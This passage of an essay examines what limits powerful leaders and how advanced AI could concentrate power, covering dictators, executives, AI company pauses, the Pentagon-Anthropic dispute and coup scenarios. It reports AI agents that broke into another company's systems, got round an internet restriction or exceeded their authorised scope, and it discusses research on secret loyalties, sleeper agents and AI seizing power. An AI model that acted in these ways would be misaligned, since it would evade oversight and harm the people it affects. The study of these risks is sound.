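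The estimated effect was 2.1 percentage points among the 29 autocrats, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. In Mozambique, for example, output shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and ruled through a single party. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, output grew by 2.4% a year under a successor who moved towards markets and made peace with the rebels. Among autocracies, growth changed clearly after the deaths of nine leaders who ruled without political parties, but not after the deaths of 15 whose countries had parties.

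These results suggest that concentrated power frees the person at the top. They also suggest that leaders use that freedom very differently, since growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a leader died.

The samples are small, so Berry and Fowler's *Leadership or luck?* (2021) used a different method that covers every change of leader. Berry and Fowler shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, kept the length of each term the same, and checked whether the real order fitted the growth figures better than the shuffled ones. Leaders accounted for about 23% of the variation in growth in countries that were always autocracies, although a result this strong would arise by chance about one time in 19. They found no effect in countries that were always democracies.

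Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, are much more sceptical about individual leaders. Of 650 leaders who served at least three years, only about 45 had an effect on growth that could be distinguished from luck. Autocrats were not especially common among these, because growth in autocracies fluctuates for many other reasons. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who repeatedly won elections, had the best record. Easterly and Pennings also found that leader quality varies more in autocracies, so they agree with Jones and Olken about the general pattern but doubt that anyone can say which autocrats were good for growth.

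None of these studies measures freedom directly. Berry and Fowler point out that democracies may choose leaders of similar quality, in which case a change of leader would make little difference even if each had plenty of freedom to act. Growth is also a demanding test, because a dictator who cannot affect the national economy may still be able to decide which of his subjects go to prison.

### Competitors who punish weakness

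A dictator whose allies cannot threaten him may still face a threat from a neighbour. Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, asks what happens to a group of peaceful tribes if one of them turns to conquest. The aggressor may destroy a neighbour, or absorb it and put its people to work. A neighbour may also flee to some poor and inaccessible place, or defend itself successfully, for which it must copy the aggressor's weapons and organisation. The aggressor's methods spread in all four cases. Schmookler concludes that "no one is free to choose peace", because any single tribe can force the others to seek power.

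The argument requires only a variety of societies, some conflict between them, and no higher authority to stop it. Over the centuries, the societies that are good at fighting will replace or reshape the rest, whether or not rulers are greedy or cruel.

Schmookler himself says that this process is slow and does not determine particular events. If refusing to arm carries a 1% risk of conquest each year, a ruler who refuses has an 82% chance of getting through a 20-year reign. A society that kept up the policy for 1,000 years would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding conquest. So competition can determine what kinds of society survive while leaving each ruler a good deal of choice.

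Japan's warlords used guns on a huge scale in the sixteenth century. After one family, the Tokugawa, brought the whole country under its authority, gunmaking dwindled for two centuries because no rival at home made guns necessary and few foreigners could reach Japan. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had built a modern army and navy. Ruling as a single organisation had freed Japan's rulers from competition only until someone stronger came from outside.

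Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, described a similar limit on elected governments in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a government plans a rule that would reduce profits, businesses may invest less and hire fewer people. Voters then blame the government for the unemployment. Businesses don't have to intend this as a punishment or consult each other. Lindblom called the market a prison because he thought the prospect of such unemployment was enough to keep many reforms off the agenda.

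François Mitterrand's France is the standard example of investors limiting what a government can do. After his election in 1981, his government nationalised banks and large firms and raised wages and benefits. Investors moved money abroad, the government devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. Yet the market that Lindblom called a prison must still leave governments considerable choice over policy. Taxes take more than 40% of national income in Denmark and little more than a quarter in the United States, and both countries have plenty of private investment.

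### How much room executives have

Company executives should feel competition most directly. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in the 1960s that they still have some discretion, because owners dismiss a manager only when profits fall below an acceptable minimum. Suppose a firm could make a profit of 100 and its owners will accept 80. The manager can spend 20 on a grand headquarters, higher wages or safer products. If new competitors cut the firm's maximum profit to 82, the manager has only 2 to spend on these things.

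*Managerial Discretion* (1987), by the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein, focuses on how much freedom executives have. They argued that this depends on the industry, the firm and the person. The head of a fast-growing software company has many more options than the head of a regulated water utility. Hambrick and Finkelstein were responding to a dispute among scholars over whether a firm's environment or its executives decide its fate.

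In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan examined what managers do with more freedom by studying American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and so protected managers from one way of losing their jobs. Firms covered by these laws raised wages, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones, and became less profitable. The managers apparently used their freedom mostly to avoid trouble.

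The effects of individual executives are harder to find. Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to the chief executives of nearly 600 large American firms and found no significant effect on eight of nine outcomes, including return on assets. The exception was how much cash a firm held. Earlier studies had reported large effects, but Berry and Fowler argue that many of them credited executives with trends that would have happened anyway. The finding could mean that competition forces executives into the same decisions, or that firms hire and reward people who choose to make similar ones.

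Berry and Fowler's results for sports coaches show why such measurements of influence should not be read as measurements of freedom. American football teams replace about a quarter of their coaches every year, and coaches who lose are much more likely to be replaced. Coaches still account for about a fifth of the variation in how often a professional team wins. They influence how well the team competes, but they are not free to pursue anything other than winning. Likewise, an executive may transform a company and still be unable to give up a profitable but harmful product.

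### AI companies under pressure

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 tested the power of supporters. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answered at the time to the board of a non-profit, whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had lost their seats.

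Four votes were formally enough to remove Altman, but the board also needed employees to stay. Employees could easily leave for Microsoft, a rich partner that wanted them, and they had money at stake because a planned share sale valued the company at around 86 billion dollars. Had the directors held out, much of the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft. The crisis therefore shows supporters and a competitor limiting the board, but not limiting Altman in the same way, since they were on his side.

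By 2026 the leaders of AI companies were openly complaining about competition. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported that Altman promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

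An agreement among companies to limit their pace would have the same weakness as a price cartel, since a company could gain a lead by secretly breaking it. Evaluators inside each company might help by making breaches easier to detect.

NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, later that month. A company can withstand one resignation far more easily than OpenAI's board could have withstood 700.

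An executive's claim that competition leaves no choice is weak evidence, however, because it also excuses whatever the executive goes on doing. What companies did in 2026 is more informative:

- In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).
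- Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.
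- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, investors did not abandon OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that same week that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

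So a rich company near the front could pause for some weeks, and perhaps longer on a single product. A strict reading of Schmookler would allow less freedom than this. But the pauses followed alarming incidents, and a company that releases a model prone to breaking into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Pausing may therefore have been the profitable choice as well as the safer one. No company has yet shown that it could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

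### Whether limits on the elite help anyone else

A leader who has to please ten generals is constrained, but in a way that helps the generals rather than the public. Selectorate theory predicts that this changes as the coalition grows. Suppose the dictator in the earlier example, who has a revenue of 100, can build a clean water system that costs 60 and is worth 5 to every person in the country. If he has ten supporters who need 6 each, paying them in cash costs 60, while building the system and paying them 1 each costs 70, so he pays cash. With fifteen supporters, cash costs 90, while the system and the payments of 1 cost 75. The system is now the cheaper way to keep his supporters, so he builds it and everyone gets clean water.

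Bueno de Mesquita applied the theory to one man in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007). As king of the Belgians, Leopold could do little without ministers who had the support of parliament, and laws passed during his reign limited child labour. Over the same years, he ran a brutal rubber regime in the Congo by decree. Racism must explain part of the difference, since many Europeans under parliaments also tolerated atrocities in colonies, but the comparison shows that the same person can behave very differently when nobody can stop him.

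Limits on a leader's freedom can also hurt the people they rule, by preventing the leader from ending a harmful practice. In 1789 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II decreed that many of his peasants would pay their lords in cash instead of forced labour, and would keep about 70% of what they produced. The nobles resisted so fiercely that his brother and successor withdrew the decree the following year.

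Competition can constrain a whole group of powerful people in the same way. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, asked the British government to restrict children's work in their industry. In their petition, which Marx quotes in *Capital* (1867), the firms said that they deplored the evils of the system but could not prevent them by any agreement among manufacturers. A firm that sent the children it employed home earlier would have had higher costs than its competitors. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries in 1864, which took away some of the owners' legal freedom but let them restrict children's work, as they had said they wanted to do.

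OpenAI similarly called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Such rules would stop an American company from gaining an advantage over its American rivals by being less careful, but they would not bind Chinese companies in the way that Parliament could bind every pottery in Staffordshire.

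## What advanced AI changes

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had to take him back because OpenAI could not run without the 700 employees who were threatening to leave. If AI systems had been able to do those employees' jobs, the directors could have let them leave. Rulers similarly depend on soldiers, tax officials and prison guards, who sometimes refuse orders.

Advanced AI could change power over individuals by replacing people who might refuse an order, giving a few people sole use of the strongest systems, and making governments and companies less dependent on the public's work and taxes. The first two changes would mostly help someone who wants to become the only final authority. But governments and companies could stop depending on the public without anyone being in charge of them all.

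### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could assist a coup. Even dictators need people to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power through society. Machines that obeyed a single person would remove that need. He could use them to put down protests and do strikers' work, and after the coup he could replace the people who had helped him.

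Machines would also make a plot easier to hide, because fewer people would need to know about it. If each person who knows about a planned coup has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has about a 90% chance.

Replacing officials with AI could matter long before anyone built a robot army. East Germany employed one Stasi officer for every 165 or so people, and the United States would need about two million officers to match that ratio. If a model could read a person's file for ten cents, reading a file on every American would cost about 34 million dollars.

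Copies of one model also tend to refuse or obey together, unlike people. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 100 will refuse, and their officers have to worry about a mutiny. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and that model has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that every robot fires.

A machine might also obey someone other than whoever appears to control it. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who has his company's AI build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until a system that has it controls a country's military robots. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until something triggers it. But those behaviours were much simpler than a loyalty that survives several rounds of redesign and testing.

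One proposed safeguard is for armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how many systems a plotter needs. Suppose each supplier's system has a 5% chance of being secretly disloyal, independently of the others. With three suppliers, the chance that all three systems are disloyal is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal is 14%, up from 5% with one supplier. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the loyal systems will fight the disloyal ones, much as a dictator's counterweight forces protect him only if they will shoot at the army.

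There are good reasons to doubt that any of this is close. The scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out, and the military one also requires robots that can do an infantryman's job. The machines would also depend on technicians and on workers in power stations and chip factories, who could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can now. However, a leader would have to win over far fewer of these people than soldiers, and selectorate theory suggests that he could buy their support more cheaply.

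A would-be dictator would also have to trust his AI systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had asked them to, and a plotter might reasonably hesitate to give such systems control of an army. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI with hidden aims could still carry out the coup and seize power for itself later. Unreliable AI makes a plotter less likely to end up in control, but everyone else could still lose power to the AI.

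### The best systems in a few hands

A person with exclusive use of the best AI could have an enormous staff. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second. Nobody knows how much computing a human brain does, but estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert. Even a million tireless strategists and hackers would be more than most governments have.

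Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build advanced AI, and executives at those companies could restrict access to it on security grounds. A small lead might also become a large one once AI does the research. If a company is three months ahead and its AI speeds up research tenfold, it can make progress that would previously have taken 30 months before its rivals reach the point where it started.

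So far rivals have usually matched a new leading model within months, and a company that keeps its best system secret can't earn money by selling it. Research also needs experiments that use scarce chips, so ten times as much thinking may speed up progress by much less than ten times. How much an exclusive lead matters depends mostly on which of these effects is stronger.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Keeping a model that can find security flaws away from criminals is sensible, but it also lets a few people decide who can use it. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such capabilities among several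 independent bodies and building security that even senior executives cannot bypass.

### When nobody needs the public

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people to function. As AI becomes cheaper and better at one job after another, companies and governments that keep using people fall behind those that don't. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that need few workers can spend their profits on shaping laws and the media.

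Rivalry between employers would speed up the replacement of workers by software rather than prevent it. If software can do a job for less than a worker can live on, a hundred competing employers protect the worker no better than one.

Governments could lose interest in their citizens in a similar way. Suppose a government takes 40% of everything produced, and a health programme costing 10 would raise workers' output by 30. The programme would bring in 12 in extra tax, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the patients would pay for it. If machines take over two-thirds of the work, the same programme might raise output by only 10 and bring in 4, so a self-interested ruler like Olson's stationary bandit would cancel it.

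Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when a government can live on revenue other than taxes. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so money that does not come from taxpayers need not ruin institutions that already work well. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff it, while a government run by AI might not need its citizens even for that.

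Pensioners are a more encouraging example. Few of them do paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, because they vote and because their families care about them. Usefulness is therefore not the only thing that protects people. But votes protect people only while officials and soldiers respect the results, so this protection could weaken if machines replace those officials and soldiers.

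Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI surpasses them at everything, because limited computing power will go to the tasks where it is worth most, leaving the rest to people. They may be right, but that does not guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Voters could also respond to a gradual change by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. They would have to do so while their work still gave them some bargaining power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no firm date for when that would end.

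### One project or several

If AI could concentrate power this much, it matters how many organisations build it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the existing rivalry with a merged effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The research organisation Forethought published both this paper and *AI-Enabled Coups*, so neither is independent support for the other.

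| Issue | What a single project would change | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | No Western competitor to hurry past | Regulation could also slow several companies, which sometimes compete to look safer |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead | China might pool its own chips, and one large bureaucracy might be slower |
| Concentration of power | No Western rival to expose abuses or compete for customers | Rules could make the project share its models |
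| Security | Fewer systems to defend, and more money to defend them | A more valuable target would attract more serious attacks |

The effect on China is the hardest to predict. If America is 12 months ahead and gains six more by merging its AI projects, its lead grows to 18 months, and it could slow down for that long without falling behind. If China then merges its own projects and gains eight months, America's lead falls to ten. Forethought thinks that a single project would be better at protecting its models from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

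Its main concern about a sole project is power. Such a project would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, and no Western rival with the expertise to catch it building secret loyalties into them. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can more easily give attention to one project than to five. Its charter could limit what it may do and require it to share its models, but without a company's need for customers, it would share them only as long as the rules required it.

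Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but stresses that it is very uncertain about this. It also thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

People who agree about everything in the table can still disagree about merging the projects, because much depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of disaster from this below 10%. Suppose that merging would cut this risk by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. If the risk from AI is 5%, merging lowers it by one percentage point but raises the risk of dictatorship by three. If the risk from AI is 40%, merging lowers it by eight points, which is well worth the added risk of dictatorship.

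The best argument for a single AI project is that it could pause development. In 2026, some companies paused for weeks while their competitors carried on. The head of a sole Western project could pause for a year without losing customers to a Western rival. China could still catch up, so some people would prefer an international project that includes it. That project would be a single organisation because its governing board would make the final decisions, but no member government could give it orders alone.

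The history of nuclear weapons suggests that an international AI project would be hard to set up. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The government of the country that hosted an international project's computers could also seize them, much as Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, although most of the company's shareholders were British or French.

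Some people expect AI development to end up in one project because it costs so much. Forethought replies that a market worth more than twice the cost of building AGI can support two projects. If sales are worth 100 and each project costs 40, two projects can take 50 each and cover their costs. This holds only if competition doesn't push prices down too far. If the two share only 70, each gets 35 and one will drop out.

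Liberals argue that having several employers protects workers, because they can leave one for another. The same argument supports having several AI projects, since both customers and engineers who report wrongdoing could go elsewhere. But the American companies all operate under one government, which is also an important customer, so having several projects may provide less independence than it appears to. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how much independence it provides.

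### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

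In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with people's data. The surveillance concern is serious because agencies can already buy Americans' location records without a warrant. A contract that forbids only illegal surveillance would let them use AI to go through everything they have bought.

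The government also had a serious objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier on which military operations depend should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. Voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a government.

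On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions.

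Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal designation, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

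### What the rivals agreed to

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed in February to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

According to the extracts that OpenAI published, its contract also allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but listed surveillance laws that the Pentagon had to follow. The contract barred the models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. OpenAI said it would run the models only on its own cloud, keep its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. After public criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

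The companies' terms differ mainly in what happens if the law allows something the company opposes. Anthropic's terms would still have forbidden it. OpenAI's original terms mostly followed existing law and policy, so the government could loosen some of the limits by changing its own rules. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard without announcing any exceptions. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". As Anthropic's chief executive, he was not a neutral judge, and if OpenAI does control the filters, it may be able to enforce its weaker limits better than Anthropic could enforce its stricter ones. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the full contracts.

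### Whether competition weakened the refusal

For the Pentagon, the AI companies were substitutes, so it needed only one to agree. If each of four suppliers has a 50% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, all four refuse only about 6% of the time. One of Anthropic's business partners also switched, replacing Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Competition clearly made Anthropic's refusal less able to stop the government from getting what it wanted.

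But competition may also have protected Anthropic. If it had been the only supplier, the government would have had a much stronger reason to compel it under the Defense Production Act. A merged national project under government control could probably not have refused. The refusal may also have improved the terms of OpenAI's contract, because it drew public attention to that contract just before OpenAI tightened it. Workers at competing companies took Anthropic's side too. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies submitted a brief to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, arguing that the punishment would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI openly.

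The rivals were also not perfect substitutes. In April senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about collaborating on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, had begun to use it. Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had a model the government could not easily get elsewhere. This should make liberals uneasy, because a company in that position is better able to refuse a government but can also do more harm if it misuses its power.

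### What the courts added

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures at issue in one case on 26 March and ruled on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the other law, and ruled on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
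|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Main reason the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The government's measures were illegal | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The official justification was a single four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The court also held that the law gave Hegseth no power to order a boycott by all military contractors, but stressed that his department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

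The appeals court used a broader definition of risk that did not require bad intentions, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. It held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. The judges accepted that the department had skipped a required procedure, but considered the error harmless. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

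Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and given it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

This difference could matter well beyond Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A contract that allows all lawful uses is compatible with that in principle, since a coup is illegal. But if a government may exclude a supplier because its model might refuse at a critical moment, companies have a reason to sell it models that never refuse.

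On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March order is on hold, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* identified no further action since Lin made her order permanent.

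While both court rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the rest of the government cannot carry out Trump's ban, and military contractors can use Claude for their other work. Limiting the punishment in this way helps any company thinking of refusing a government, because losing one large customer is much easier to survive than losing every customer that also sells to the military. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the people it would watch were not parties to either case.

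### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. According to AP, Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

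Like the Staffordshire potters, the AI companies can be more careful if their competitors are too. But the accord is only a promise, not a law like the one the potters got.

The controls could reduce the danger of secret loyalties, since an executive would find it harder to tamper with a model that outsiders inspect. They would do much less to restrain the government. An auditor can confirm that a model obeys its authorised user, but that obedience harms the public if the user is an agency spying on them. Trump, who had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, also said that he would choose the person to oversee the accord, so the companies' supervisor would answer to him.

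## Which form lasts longer and which does more harm

Nothing obliges the six companies to keep to the White House accord after Trump leaves office, and it may end sooner. An arrangement with far more power over people could also be short-lived, and how long it lasted would matter to the people under it as much as how strict it was.

Suppose that three states control everyone in the world, that each has a 2% chance of collapsing in any year, and that nothing similar replaces a state once it has collapsed. If the collapses are independent, the first comes after 17 years on average, the second after 42 and the third after 91. A single world state with the same yearly risk would last 50 years on average.

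Whether three states outlast one therefore depends on whether one refuge is enough. If everybody can move to the first free country, they wait 17 years on average, instead of the 50 they would wait under a single state. If nobody can move, each person waits for their own state to collapse, which also takes 50 years on average. Many countries were free in 1938, but refugees from Nazi Germany often could not get into them.

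These figures depend heavily on the assumption that one collapse neither causes another nor prompts the surviving states to reverse it.

| Controllers | Average wait for the first refuge | Average wait until no controller is left standing |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 50 years | 50 years |
| Three that collapse independently | 17 years | 91 years |
| Three that always collapse together | 50 years | 50 years |
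| Three whose survivors restore a fallen one after five years on average | 17 years | More than 2,000 years |

Europe's monarchies came close to the last of these arrangements after Napoleon's defeat. Austrian troops put down revolutions in Naples and Piedmont in 1821, a French army restored the Spanish king's full powers in 1823, and Russia helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt in 1849. But the monarchies were still rivals, and their cooperation broke down after about 40 years, when Austria sided against Russia during the Crimean War.

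Soviet troops rescued communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send them again, and six communist governments in eastern Europe lost power within months. These governments had largely answered to Moscow, so they resembled one organisation more than six separate ones.

### How long regimes and cartels have lasted

In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted dictatorships by who controls them. Military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, these averages would mean yearly risks of about 11%, 7% and 4%.

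She explains this by what members of the elite lose when they give up power. Officers can return to their barracks and keep their careers, and many care more about holding the army together than about governing, so they often withdraw when they disagree badly. Party officials have no such career to return to, so rival factions usually prefer sharing power to losing it. A dictator's cronies have even less to fall back on, but their regime often ends when he dies or runs out of money to pay them. A regime's life is therefore shorter when the people running it are able to leave.

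Geddes also found strong evidence that all kinds of regime change are more likely during economic downturns. A worldwide slump could therefore bring down several regimes at once, so anyone who assumes that regimes collapse independently is being optimistic about how soon a refuge will appear.

In *Autocratic Breakdown*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) revised the data so that a regime could outlive its leader. For example, when Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, from the same ruling group, took over and little else changed. The data also record what replaces a regime, which is often another autocracy. If each regime lasts 23 years and half give way to a similar one, dictatorship itself lasts 46 years on average.

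Each of these regimes was a single organisation inside its own country, so their lifespans cannot show whether a network would have lasted longer. But rivalry between countries did affect them. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, note that military and one-party dictatorships had drawn support from great-power rivalry, and that the end of the Cold War led indirectly to transitions in such regimes. Mobutu Sese Seko, for instance, ruled Zaire for over 30 years with American support, and fell in 1997 after the United States stopped needing him against the Soviet Union.

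Cartels offer more direct evidence on networks. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews many studies and finds that cartels last about five years on average. Few last close to that long, because many break up within a year and many others last far longer. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for a later sample of international cartels from the 1990s.

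Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that collapsed because members cheated, quarrelled or faced new competitors. The risk that a cartel would end, from any cause, rose significantly after 1995, when the authorities began to pursue international cartels more actively. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were also more likely to break up on their own. This is consistent with the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of punishment holds a pact together. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so frequent punishment is a sign that the threat is failing.

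Data on how long cartels last leave out those that were never caught and those that collapsed before leaving any records. Cartel lifespans also depend on antitrust authorities, and no such authority stands above the world's most powerful states. A pact among those states might last longer than one among firms, although a breakaway province could disrupt it much as a new competitor disrupts a cartel.

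On these figures, party dictatorships have lasted about three to five times as long as the average pact among rivals. However, a network of rivals can survive the end of a pact. Workers still need an employer after employers stop fixing wages together. Europe's system of rival states has lasted for centuries, although almost every government and alliance within it has fallen.

### Three superstates

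George Orwell thought that rivalry could make tyranny more stable. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945, Orwell Foundation website), he argued that weapons which are expensive and hard to make favour despotism, while cheap ones such as rifles give ordinary people a chance. Because the bomb was so expensive, he expected "two or three monstrous super-states" to divide the world. *Orwell foresees the 21st century* (Pearls and Irritations, 2025) quotes his remark that the third super-state, an East Asia dominated by China, was still "potential rather than actual".

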